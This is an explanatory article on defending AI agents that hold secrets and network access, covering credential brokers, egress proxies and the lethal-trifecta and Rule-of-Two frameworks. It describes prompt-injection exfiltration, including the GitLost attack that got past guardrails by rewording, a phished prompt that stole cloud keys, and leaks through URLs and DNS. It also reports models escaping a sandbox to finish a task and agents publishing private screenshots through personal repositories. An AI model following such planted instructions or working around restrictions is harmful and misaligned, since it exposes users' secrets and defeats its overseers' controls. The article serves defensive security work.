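# Splitting secrets and network access across components to contain compromised AI agents

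## Why an agent that holds secrets and can reach the network is a risk

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools such as a shell, a browser or a web service, reads the results, and picks the next call. To be useful, it often needs secrets, meaning passwords, keys and any other data that must stay private, and it can often send data over the internet. An agent with both can leak the secrets if an attacker tricks it, its user makes a mistake, or the model judges badly. One family of defences assumes that such failures will sometimes happen, and splits the system into separately confined components so that no component under the agent's control can both read a secret and send it out. The idea goes back to computer security research of the 1970s.

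### A leak from one planted sentence

Suppose a developer at a software company tells a coding agent to fix an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests) in a private code repository. The agent has a token for reading and writing the repository and, in the machine's settings, a key to the company's cloud account that the test suite needs. It can download libraries from a package registry and read documentation on the web. The issue quotes a bug report submitted through a customer web form. Near the end, the report includes a one-sentence instruction for whoever works on the bug to collect the machine's settings and post them to a diagnostics address, which belongs to an attacker.

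The harness, the program that runs the loop, sends the model the developer's request and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case to read the issue. The harness carries out the call and appends the issue's text to everything the model has seen so far, so the developer's request and the customer's paragraph are now part of the same text. If the model treats the planted sentence as part of the job, it next calls a shell command that prints the settings, including the cloud key, and then makes a web request containing the key. The agent then fixes the bug, so the developer gets a working patch and has no reason to look further.

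The planted sentence is a prompt injection, meaning instructions in content the agent reads that the model follows as if its user had given them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also mixes trusted and untrusted text. The cloud key and the repository token are credentials, strings that let their holder act on another system. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised. An attacker can use the key just as well from his own machine. Egress is the ability to send data out of the environment by any route, and exfiltration means moving a secret to someone who should not have it. Many coding agents run their commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a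 container or virtual machine. A sandbox would not have helped in this story, because the key would have been inside it and the network would have been open.

*GitLost* (Levi), published by the security company Noma in July 2026, describes a working attack of this kind on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service in which an agent reads issues and responds on its own. The targeted workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue. It could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post comments. Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository, disguised as a request from a sales executive, and the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted it as a public comment. The researchers needed no password and no access to the organisation. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi varied the wording until one version got past them. The data left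 through an issue comment, which would not appear on a list of open network connections.

### Attackers, users and the model itself

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups the dangers by whether they start with an external attacker, a user, or the model. The customer's planted sentence is an external attack.

An agent can leak secrets because its user is malicious, careless or misled. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague into starting the company's coding agent with a ready-made prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the file that holds Amazon cloud credentials, encode it and send it to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that looks for instructions the user did not give would not have caught this, because the instructions came from the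 user. In the running example, the developer could paste in a malicious prompt even if the issue contained nothing malicious.

Agents can also leak data without an attacker. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reported that agents had posted internal images from more than 300 organisations, including billing records. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, traces the leaks to a missing feature in GitHub's command-line program, which could put text into a pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review) but could not attach an image. When developers asked for before-and-after pictures of a change, the agents created new public repositories, uploaded the pictures there and linked to them. In 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's personal username, so checks on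 the company's own account would never have found it. Customers' billing details were exposed whether this counts as misbehaviour or as a clumsy workaround. Anthropic expects more capable models to make fewer plain errors but to get better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. It has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

Real incidents do not always fit one of these categories. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI, which runs AI models as a service, told customers in November 2026 that some of their prompts from June and July had leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's coding agents had mistakenly committed a credential to a public repository, and that an outsider then used it to break into a private repository and download prompt samples.

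This is a good reason to want a defence that does not depend on the cause. Anthropic argues that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can exfiltrate them from it, whatever the cause. Research designs follow this principle to different degrees. *Trident* (2026) checks tool calls with a program whose guarantees do not rest on any AI model, and it assumes an attacker who knows the whole design. But it also trusts the user and the user's direct instructions, so the phished employee falls outside its threat model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) treats the cloud-hosted model as untrusted, whether it is misaligned, injected or actively malicious. It argues that an injection does real harm only if it moves private data to an unauthorised place or triggers an action outside the agent's permissions. Designers can block both outcomes, but to block the injections themselves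 they would have to anticipate every possible wording.

Defences against prompt injection have improved a lot, though. In late 2025, Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarised a study in which fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and adjusted their attacks as they went. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, and human attackers in a prize competition beat all of them. For Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of about 0.1% for a single attempt on a standard injection benchmark, and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. But an attacker can submit a hundred bug reports through a customer web form as easily as one. Human approval can fail too, since users of Anthropic's coding agent approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw.

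### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025 Willison gave developers a test that doesn't require knowing attack success rates. An agent is open to data theft if it has what he called the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The coding agent in the example has all three, because it holds the private code and the key, reads the customer's paragraph, and can reach the web. Willison also counts loading an image or giving the user a link to click as external communication, since the address can carry stolen data out.

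Willison backed this with a list of 14 products in which researchers had found such holes, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leak, without making the model any harder to trick. People who assemble their own agents have no vendor to do that for them. Much of this assembly uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. GitHub's own MCP server had the complete trifecta: it could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests that anyone could see.

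Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the test into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all of them and cannot start over with an empty context, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does.

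The two ideas overlap heavily, and Meta credits Willison. The main difference is that Meta's version also covers changing state. The trifecta covers only data theft, so it leaves out cases where an agent hijacked by prompt injection deletes a database or sends a payment. Willison called Meta's addition a neat fix for this gap in his scheme.

Every way of obeying the rule has a drawback for the coding agent. Meta describes an internal coding agent that has B and C and avoids A by filtering everything it reads according to who wrote it. That filter would remove the customer's paragraph from the issue, including the description of the bug. An agent with A and C couldn't see the cloud key or the private code, so it would struggle to fix that code. With A and B, a person has to check whatever goes out, and given the 93% approval figure, that person would probably approve most of it. Meta also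 allows an agent to change configuration partway through. For instance, it could browse the web first, then gain access to internal systems once its outside communication is permanently disabled.

Meta's original diagram labelled the overlap of any two circles "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within days of the rule's publication, Willison objected that A and C together can do damage without any private data, and that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity (commenting as simonw, 2025, in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*). He is right about the damage, because an agent that reads hostile web pages and can post messages can post the attacker's messages. Meta changed the "Safe" label. A partial reply to Willison is that B covers every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without B can only alter things that matter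 little. This holds if someone has correctly identified which systems matter.

B and C are the more troublesome pair for leaks. The agents that published the screenshots did so without any hostile input, because they had private images and a way to publish them. Meta lists agent mistakes among the threats the rule does not cover, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege. Separating B and C helps prevent leaks caused by a model's own mistakes, which filtering the input does not address.

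### A small model of the separation

To see what separating secrets from network access requires, let K(c) be the secrets that component c can read, N(c) its direct routes to the outside, and U(c) the untrusted input that reaches it. The undivided coding agent is a single component with all three non-empty, which is the trifecta described earlier.

The separation rule is that no component the agent controls has both K and N: for every such component c, either K(c) or N(c) is empty. The rule does not depend on U, so it applies whether the problem comes from a web form, a phished developer or the model. It is limited to components the agent controls because a credential broker, which sits outside the sandbox and adds the real key to approved requests, needs both a secret and a network connection.

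Suppose the company now splits its coding agent in two. The agent's shell runs in a sandbox with no network access. When the agent needs documentation, it passes a web address to a separate fetcher, which downloads the page and returns the text.

| Component | K (secrets) | N (direct routes out) | U (untrusted input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | private code, cloud key | none | the issue, fetched pages |
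| Fetcher | none | the web | the pages it downloads |

(The table leaves out the connection to the model's provider, which has itself served as an exit in at least one reported attack.)

No component has both secrets and network access, so the separation rule holds, but the key still gets out. The agent follows the planted sentence and asks the fetcher for a page on the attacker's site, with the key lightly encoded at the end of the URL. The fetcher, which holds no secrets, requests the page as designed, and the attacker reads the key in his server's log.

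The split design fails a stronger requirement, the path condition. An arrow runs from one component to another if the first can pass data to the second, through a call, a shared file or any other means. The path condition is that there is no chain c₀ → c₁ → … → cₙ in which c₀ holds a secret (K(c₀) is non-empty), cₙ can reach the outside (N(cₙ) is non-empty), and a compromised cᵢ determines the content or destination of what is sent. A chain can consist of one component, so an undivided agent fails as well. In the split design, the chain is sandbox → fetcher, and the sandbox composes the address.

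N includes only direct routes because an administrator can read those off a configuration file, whereas indirect routes are found only if somebody looks for them. The sandbox had an indirect route out all along, through the fetcher, and one could fairly argue that N should include it. The two conditions would then be nearly the same.

The path condition also depends on which components we count as compromised. The narrow choice is U, the components an outsider can reach with text. After the screenshot leak, it seems better to be cautious and count any component that runs a model or runs code that a model wrote.

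The company could restrict the fetcher to addresses that come from trusted sources and block any the agent has constructed, as Meta suggests for a travel assistant. This removes most of the risk, but the agent can still leak information through its choice of permitted page. An attacker who can see which of 1,024 permitted pages the fetcher requests learns log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits each time. A 40-character key over a 64-character alphabet holds 240 bits, so 24 requests are enough to leak it. Limiting the number of requests therefore limits how much the agent can leak.

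A hijacked coding agent can also leak secrets without sending a web request itself. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that it can write the request into the program it is working on. The code then passes from the sandbox through the repository to the company's production servers, which have network access and quite possibly more powerful keys, and the leak happens when the new version goes live. The researchers' guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They accept that this rules out agents for arbitrary tasks, and they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

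Another approach is to track sensitive data. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes marking the data when the agent reads it and blocking any tool call that would carry marked data to an unauthorised destination. The address with the key in its tail would carry the mark, so it would never reach the fetcher. This comes close to enforcing the path condition directly. But once a model has read the key, anything it writes afterwards might depend on the key, so a strict system ends up marking nearly everything. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of agents and information flow, notes that such systems often relax their own guarantee to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine that relaxation most closely. It also distinguishes an attacker's control over which actions run (control flow) from control over the data those actions carry (data flow).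 Even if nobody can alter an agent's list of actions, the agent may still fill in a permitted action with the wrong contents.

### Where the idea comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection, and two of them underlie everything above. Least privilege means that each program runs with only the powers its job requires. Keeping a cloud key in the settings only because the test suite looks for it clearly violates this principle. Separation of privilege means that a lock needing two keys, held by different people, is more secure than a lock needing one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to expose the information. With agents, these three failures correspond to a model that makes a mistake, a model that has been prompt-injected and a malicious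 user. The comparison is loose in one respect, because the two keys together allow legitimate access, while K and N together allow a leak.

A closer precedent is Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who gives data to someone else's program, the service, and wants to be sure it cannot leak the data to the service's owner. The service might leak it through a file, a message, the amount on the bill, or changes in its load on the machine that another program can detect. Forbidding the service to call any other program would prevent most of these leaks but leave it of little use. Lampson instead proposed a transitivity rule, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. The fetcher breaks this rule because it accepts calls from a confined sandbox and is itself open to the whole web. For channels that must stay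 open, Lampson wanted the customer, not the service, to determine what is sent, as the path condition also requires. Where full enforcement is impractical, he suggested limiting how much data the channel can carry.

He also noticed that a service that leaks data generally leaves no evidence, whereas one that does its job badly gives wrong answers. Anthropic describes the same problem in agents. After a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows a successful, authorised call.

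## Keeping credentials outside the agent's environment

The coding agent's cloud key was in the sandbox because the test suite reads it from there. But the tests only need the cloud provider to accept their requests, so a credential broker can keep the key outside the sandbox and add it to each request after the request leaves. If a compromised agent then prints the machine's settings, it finds only a placeholder that doesn't work anywhere else.

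### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent needs to read an issue through GitHub's API. The steps below follow OpenAI's documentation for its hosted sandboxes, with details from other vendors where they explain a step more fully.

Before the session, an administrator puts the GitHub token in a vault, a store that accepts secrets and never returns them. She specifies that only api.github.com may receive the token and that programs in the sandbox will refer to it through the environment variable GITHUB_TOKEN. When the session starts, that variable contains a placeholder.

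The agent writes a shell command that sends GitHub a request with the variable in the authorisation header, the part of a web request that carries credentials. The shell replaces the variable with the placeholder. Network rules outside the sandbox let the request leave only through a proxy.

The request is encrypted, so the proxy must decrypt it before it can read it or change a header. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) explains how. A program verifies a website's identity by checking that an authority it trusts has signed the site's certificate. Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the sandbox trust it. When a program in the sandbox opens a connection, it first names the host it is connecting to. The proxy then uses the sandbox's authority to make a certificate for that host, completes the encrypted handshake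 in the host's place, and decrypts the request.

It then checks the destination against a list of hosts that the sandbox may connect to and a list of hosts that may receive this credential. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a similar arrangement, in which a host outside the credential's list gets the placeholder instead of the credential. Neither list limits what the agent does on GitHub. Cloudflare's customers can add such a limit because they write the program that their proxy runs. One of Cloudflare's examples blocks every request that does not use GET, the web's method for reading.

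If the request passes, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request over its own encrypted connection. GitHub's reply comes back the same way.

| Step | Sandbox and model can read | Broker can read | GitHub can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts | the placeholder | the real token | nothing |
| Agent sends the request | the request, with the placeholder | the name of the host | nothing |
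| Broker decrypts and checks | nothing new | the whole request | nothing |
| Broker forwards | nothing new | the request, with the real token | the request, with the real token |
| Reply returns | the reply | the reply | the reply |

In terms of the earlier model, the token has moved from K(sandbox) to K(broker). The separation rule allows this because the agent doesn't control the broker.

Placeholders work only when the client has to send the secret unchanged. In Amazon's cloud, the client uses the secret to sign each request and sends the signature instead of the secret, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. If the company in the running example uses Amazon, this method can't protect the key that started the trouble. For such cases, OpenAI advises leaving the key in the customer's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the one operation it needs.

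### How the products differ

The simplest variant sets up access to a resource when the sandbox starts. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting long-running agents, the customer supplies a GitHub token and a repository address. The service uses the token to clone the repository into the sandbox. The agent can then fetch and push code in that repository with ordinary Git commands, but it never handles the token and so can't use it elsewhere on GitHub.

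For tools connected through MCP, Anthropic keeps the credential in a vault behind a tool proxy. The agent asks for a tool by name, and the proxy uses a token tied to the session to look up the matching credential, then calls the outside service. The agent can request only the operations that the tool offers, so this variant restricts operations as well as destinations, but it is less flexible. The developer reference *Managed Agents* lists Amazon's, Google's and Stripe's command-line programs as not yet able to authenticate from inside the sandbox. Developers who needed one had to register a custom tool, which their own application would run with a key it already held. Anthropic later added placeholder credentials for command-line programs (*New in Claude Managed Agents*). Google's Gemini service does much the same. In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*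 (Schmid, 2026), the agent sets its GitHub token to "dummy", which satisfies the GitHub program's local check, and the proxy overwrites it in outgoing requests.

Docker's *Manage credentials* covers sandboxes on a developer's own computer. The real credentials stay in the operating system's keychain, and a variable in the sandbox holds a sentinel value such as "proxy-managed". For services that Docker already supports, the proxy on the host overwrites the authorisation header of requests to those services, whatever the variable contains. This is convenient, but any program in the sandbox that contacts GitHub does so with the developer's token, including a malicious library that the agent has just installed.

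Cloudflare doesn't need a stand-in credential. A program in the sandbox sends a request without a credential, and a handler outside the sandbox adds one. The handler can look up which sandbox is calling and choose a different credential for each. Cloudflare compares this with two older methods. The simplest and least secure is to put a long-lived token in an environment variable. A better method is to give the sandbox an identity token, which it uses to prove which job it is running and get a short-lived access token in exchange. However, many services don't accept identity tokens. Both methods put a usable credential inside the sandbox, even if only for a few minutes.

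OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, which advises developers who run their own sandboxes, warns that code written by the agent can reach the files, credentials and network of its environment. The program that carries out tool calls there needs a key to connect to OpenAI. Agent code can read this environment key, so OpenAI limits it to connecting environments. The application key, which can start sessions and run models, stays outside. For non-OpenAI credentials, OpenAI recommends a broker, which the developer must set up. It also warns that storing a key in a secrets manager doesn't keep it from the agent's code if the key is copied into the environment at start-up.

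### Anthropic takes its harness out of the container

Managed Agents originally lacked this separation. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) reports that the first version put the harness, the sandbox and the session log in a single container, so file edits were direct and nobody had to design interfaces between services.

The first problems were operational. When a container failed, its session was lost. When a session froze, engineers could not tell from outside whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped data or the container had died. They would have had to open a shell inside the container to find out, but the container often held users' data. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

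The same arrangement was a security problem because code written by the model ran in the same environment as the credentials. A prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". With the stolen tokens, an attacker could start new sessions without the original restrictions and assign them work.

The usual remedy is to give each token a narrow scope, so that a thief can do little with it. Anthropic objects that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that Claude keeps getting more capable. For instance, even a token that can only push code to one repository is enough for the attack through production code described earlier.

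This is a good argument against relying on scope alone, but it also applies to Anthropic's own solution. Moving a token behind a proxy doesn't change what the token permits, so a clever model can still push the dangerous code through the proxy. The move stops anyone from using the token elsewhere, but the scope still has to be narrow to limit what the agent can do with it during the session.

The redesign moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the container like any other tool, passing in a name and an input and getting back a string. The session log is stored separately from both. If the container fails, the harness reports a tool-call error to Claude, which can ask for a new container. If the harness fails, a new one reads the log and continues the session. Neither the harness nor the container holds the credentials, because the tool proxy fetches them from the vault.

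Anthropic reports that the median time to first token, the wait before the model's first output, fell by roughly 60%. At the 95th percentile, which marks the slowest one in twenty sessions, it fell by more than 90%. The wait fell because containers now start later. Previously, every session had to wait for a container to start and clone the repository, even if the agent never ran any code. Now the model starts at once, and a container starts only when the model calls for one. Sessions that need a container still wait for it later in the task, which time to first token does not capture. The figures therefore show that a company can put a boundary between the model's loop and the model's code without making users wait longer for a first answer, but they don't show that brokers are fast.

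The separation also lets customers keep the sandbox on their own infrastructure, or with a provider such as Cloudflare or Vercel, while Anthropic runs the agent loop. Anthropic's placeholder substitution does not cover these sandboxes, so customers have to supply a proxy or choose a provider like Vercel, whose firewall adds credentials at the network boundary.

### What outsiders found in the sandbox

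Anthropic's April post is ambiguous about whether code in the sandbox can read the Git token. It describes using the token to clone the repository and then wiring it "into the local git remote". A remote is the stored address that Git fetches from and pushes to, and developers often include a token in that address. Git keeps the address in a plain text file in the repository, so any code in the sandbox could read a token stored there. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the engineer hi120ki took the post to mean that the token is embedded in the remote, but concluded that code in the sandbox cannot reach any credentials. That conclusion is wrong if the remote contains the token itself.

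The developer reference contradicts that reading. According to *Managed Agents*, the token never enters the container, and a Git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after the request leaves the container. Anthropic's official guide, *Accessing GitHub*, covers the permissions the token needs and how to replace it, but not where it is stored. Anthropic does state that in cloud sessions of its coding agent, GitHub credentials stay encrypted on its servers and never enter the virtual machine.

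An outside inspection of a related product suggests how both descriptions could be right. In *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, the blogger derivai examined the machine behind Anthropic's Slack assistant in July 2026, largely by having Claude run diagnostics on it. Git's settings there redirected every GitHub address to a relay on the machine's own network interface. The relay served only repositories that someone had attached to the session, and it refused a request for the public Linux source code. A "local git remote" may well point to a relay like this one. However, Claude Tag is a different product from Managed Agents. The company Pluto Security inspected Managed Agents in April 2026, but it published findings only on the network proxy and the vault, not on Git. The token is probably outside the sandbox, but the evidence is mostly Anthropic's own documentation.

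Pluto Security found the token that the sandbox uses to identify itself to the network proxy. It was in ten environment variables, where any process could read it. Judging by its timestamps, the token was valid for four hours. It contained the customer's organisation number, the session number and the full list of hosts the sandbox could reach, so a prompt-injected agent could look up where it might send data. Pluto Security suggested replacing the token with a random string that reveals nothing.

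A stolen token would have been hard to use, though. When the researchers tried it from a second container, the proxy refused the request, even though a field in the token appeared to show that container binding was off. They concluded that the proxy also checks where on the network a request comes from. They could not have altered the token's contents, because Anthropic signs it. They found no vault secrets in the sandbox, but on this point their account relies on Anthropic's engineering post, which they quote.

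OpenAI's environment key could also be stolen, and its protection against misuse is its narrow scope. Whether a thief could benefit from connecting his own machine to another company's project depends on how OpenAI assigns work to environments. Relying on the key's narrow scope involves the kind of assumption about a limited token that Anthropic warned against.

### Where Cowork's agent loop runs

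Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, went through a similar change for a different reason. In its first version, the whole agent, including the loop that calls the model, ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Credentials stayed in the host's keychain from the beginning. The virtual machine received only a session token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own credentials. No process outside the virtual machine could let a command run unconfined. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, does have such a process, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can cause it to make an exception.

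When the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, any failure during the machine's startup made Cowork unusable, and Claude couldn't help diagnose the failure because it had stopped Claude too. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Anthropic judges the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach.

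In Managed Agents, moving the loop out of the container separated code from credentials. Cowork already kept them apart, and moving its loop out of the virtual machine put a program that reads untrusted text on the host, where the keychain is. That is safe as long as the loop only passes the model's commands into the virtual machine and never runs them itself. Anthropic also moved locally installed MCP servers to the host, partly because some of them need to connect to databases and other programs there. It treats them like any other software a user chooses to install. The agent can call these servers, which may hold their own credentials and have unrestricted internet access, so the virtual machine no longer fully contains the agent for users who install one.

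### Using a key without having it

Docker lets programs in a sandbox use a developer's SSH keys without possessing them. Developers use these keys to log in to other machines and to sign their code. The private key stays on the host, and programs in the sandbox can send data to a helper there to be signed, but they can't read or copy the key. A hijacked agent could still sign a malicious change in the developer's name, but only while the sandbox had access to the helper.

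Someone who steals a credential can perform every operation it permits, from any computer, until somebody revokes it. A compromised agent behind a broker can perform only the operations that the credential permits and the broker forwards, and only during the session. If the broker checks only the host name, it forwards every operation on that host, so the agent can do everything to the company's GitHub account that the token allows until the session ends.

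How quickly an administrator can cut off an agent's use of a credential depends on the product. In Cloudflare's version, the next request uses whatever secret the handler now holds, according to *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026). Running sessions on Managed Agents also pick up the change when a credential is replaced or deleted. On OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, an existing session keeps the old environment credential, and deleting it from the vault does not stop the session or revoke the token with GitHub.

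The remaining danger is known as the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write anywhere in that directory, including to the company's billing records. One user, who had no permission to write to the billing file, learned its name and gave it as the file for his debugging output. The compiler did have permission, so it overwrote the records.

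Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped for long, since the list of sensitive files kept changing. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for his output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the output. He could not give it a capability for the billing file because he did not have one.

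A credential broker can be misused in the same way. It holds the company's GitHub token and adds it to any request from the sandbox that passes its checks. Both the developer's instructions and the customer's planted sentence have shaped the agent's requests. In the GitLost attack, a broker that checked only destinations would have authenticated the requests to fetch the private file and to post the public comment, since both went to GitHub.

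Claude Tag's Git relay is closer to Hardy's solution than a list of hosts is, because it ties the agent's permission to particular repositories. If the developer attaches only the repository with the bug, a planted sentence can't make the agent access the others, at least through Git. But in Hardy's compiler, separate parts of the code wrote the statistics and the user's output, so a programmer could give each part the right authority. A language model has no such division, so both the developer and the customer may influence its next command.

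People can also use each other's credentials through a vault, even if no model misbehaves. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace could use the vaults in it. In hi120ki's example, Alice and Bob each store an access token for the note-taking service Notion, and Bob starts a session with Alice's vault. Bob's agent can then read and change Alice's notes, which Notion would not have let Bob do himself. hi120ki recommends keeping ordinary users out of the administration console and having a separate program match each person to their own vault. He also points out that the vault can't narrow a token's scope, so an agent using a Slack token through the vault can both read channels and post messages if the token permits both.

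Claude Tag deliberately gives everyone in a Slack channel the same Claude with the same connections, so a contractor can ask it for anything the team's lead can. derivai advises companies to treat the channel as the security boundary.

### How a broker can leak the credential

A carelessly configured broker can expose the real credential to an attacker. Anthropic's vault can replace placeholders in a request's headers, body or both, and it does both by default. If the GitHub token keeps this default and the agent posts a public comment containing the placeholder, the proxy would put the real token into the comment and publish it, because GitHub is an allowed destination. Where a service allows it, Anthropic recommends replacing placeholders only in headers. Docker's proxy never replaces them in bodies.

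Administrators can also leave a credential's list of hosts unrestricted. Anthropic notes in its API reference that the sandbox's own network policy is then the only limit on where the secret can go. Pluto Security found that this policy was also unrestricted by default in April 2026. With both settings open, the agent could send the placeholder to the attacker's server and the proxy would fill in the key. OpenAI is stricter and requires exact host names with no wildcards.

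Even a correctly configured broker can expose a secret through the outside service's reply, because some services repeat the request's headers in error messages that the agent can read. Docker's proxy checks for custom secrets in replies to requests where it inserted them, and masks any it finds, including versions in a few common encodings such as base64. Docker doesn't present this filter as a guarantee. It can't recognise a secret that the service has split across two fields, and it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages.

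A service can also leak a credential during normal operation. Many services exchange a long-lived secret for a temporary token that the program uses in later requests. Anthropic's proxy protects the secret in the outgoing request, but the temporary token arrives in the sandbox in full. Anthropic tells customers to make this exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

The broker is the most valuable target in the system because it holds the credentials and can read the decrypted traffic of every session it serves. Cloudflare limits the damage from a break-in by giving each sandbox its own certificate authority, whose private key never leaves a process dedicated to that sandbox. Pluto Security guessed from a certificate's name that Managed Agents uses a certificate authority for longer than Cloudflare does.

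On a developer's computer, the broker is only as safe as the host. On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker stores credentials in an ordinary file protected by file permissions. Docker can also fetch a secret by running a command on the host, and it warns users to keep any program this command uses out of folders the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could rewrite the program, and the host would run the agent's version with all the user's permissions.

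Anthropic's experience gives some reason to worry about home-made brokers. Across its products, the widely used isolation software worked, but a proxy the company wrote itself failed and let an agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account. Some brokers are also created by accident, such as a package service that logs in to a private registry with one credential on behalf of many sandboxes. Even so, one program that a security team can watch and repair seems easier to defend than a copy of every key in every sandbox.

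### Data the agent has to read

A broker works because the agent never needs to see a credential's value. The agent does need to read most other secrets to do its work. It can't fix the company's private code or summarise a contract from a placeholder. Pluto Security points out that any file or repository mounted in the sandbox is fully accessible to the agent, and so to any prompt injection that steers it. A key that someone pastes into the agent's instructions is exposed in the same way, and it also stays in the session's history.

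In the running example, a broker can remove the GitHub token from the sandbox, and the cloud key too if the company builds a tool for the requests that need signing. The private code and whatever the customer wrote in the bug report stay in the sandbox. K(sandbox) is smaller but not empty, so the separation rule still forbids a direct route from the sandbox to the outside.

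## Limiting where an agent can send data

The surest way to follow that rule is to give the sandbox no network connection. Docker can start a container this way, and Anthropic's deployment guide notes that name lookups and direct connections to other hosts then fail inside the container. The coding agent could still edit files and run tests that don't need to reach other machines, but another component would have to fetch the issue, download libraries and submit the fix for it.

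Most teams want some of those abilities back and can restore them in layers. Each layer lets the agent do more but requires closer inspection of its traffic.

| Layer | What it inspects | What it cannot see | What work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network route | nothing, since no traffic leaves | nothing leaves to be seen | every download, lookup and upload |
| One route, to a proxy | the address and port of each connection | the purpose of the connection | tools that can't use a proxy, such as most database drivers |
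| Domain filter | the host name that the program gives | the operation, the account and the contents | anything on an unlisted host |
| Method, path and account filter | the decrypted request | a secret disguised as ordinary data | unlisted operations, and programs that reject the proxy's certificate |

### Forcing traffic through the proxy

The second layer uses default deny, meaning the network refuses every connection except those on an allowlist, which here contains only the proxy.

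Developers usually point programs at a proxy by setting environment variables such as HTTP_PROXY. These variables don't force a program to use the proxy, because they work only if its code reads them. simedw demonstrates this in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* with a few lines of Python that connect directly to another server and post the word "secret". Harmless programs can skip the proxy too, because the fetch function built into Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, ignores the variables by default.

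An internal network closes this gap. Docker can create a network whose containers reach one another but have no route to the outside. An administrator puts the agent's container on that network and connects the proxy both to it and to a second network with internet access. The Python program then fails because it has no direct route to the internet. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, seem to have run into this kind of restriction without recognising it. In the forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, one user's tests got a "network unreachable" error, and another user replied that Node's fetch had to go through the proxy.

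An internal network doesn't fully isolate an agent, according to simedw. Docker's name-lookup service still works, and the agent can send data out through lookups. The agent can also reach any other port that the proxy's container exposes, and perhaps services on the host. IPv4 firewall rules don't apply to IPv6 traffic. In simedw's production system, the host therefore applies firewall rules to each agent run. These rules drop name lookups and pings, and allow connections only to the proxy's address and port. The system also disables IPv6. It still sets the proxy variables, but only so that ordinary tools can find the proxy.

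Because the proxy looks up host names itself, it can check which address each one leads to. On Amazon's cloud machines, a fixed internal address, 169.254.169.254, can supply temporary credentials for the machine's account. If an allowed name pointed to that address, a filter that compared only names would let the agent fetch the credentials. simedw's proxy rejects names that lead to internal addresses, then connects to the exact address it checked, so a second lookup can't give a different answer. Codex makes a similar check but doesn't restrict the connection to the address it checked. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says its check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends controls at a lower layer for anyone who expects hostile name servers.

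### What the filters can see

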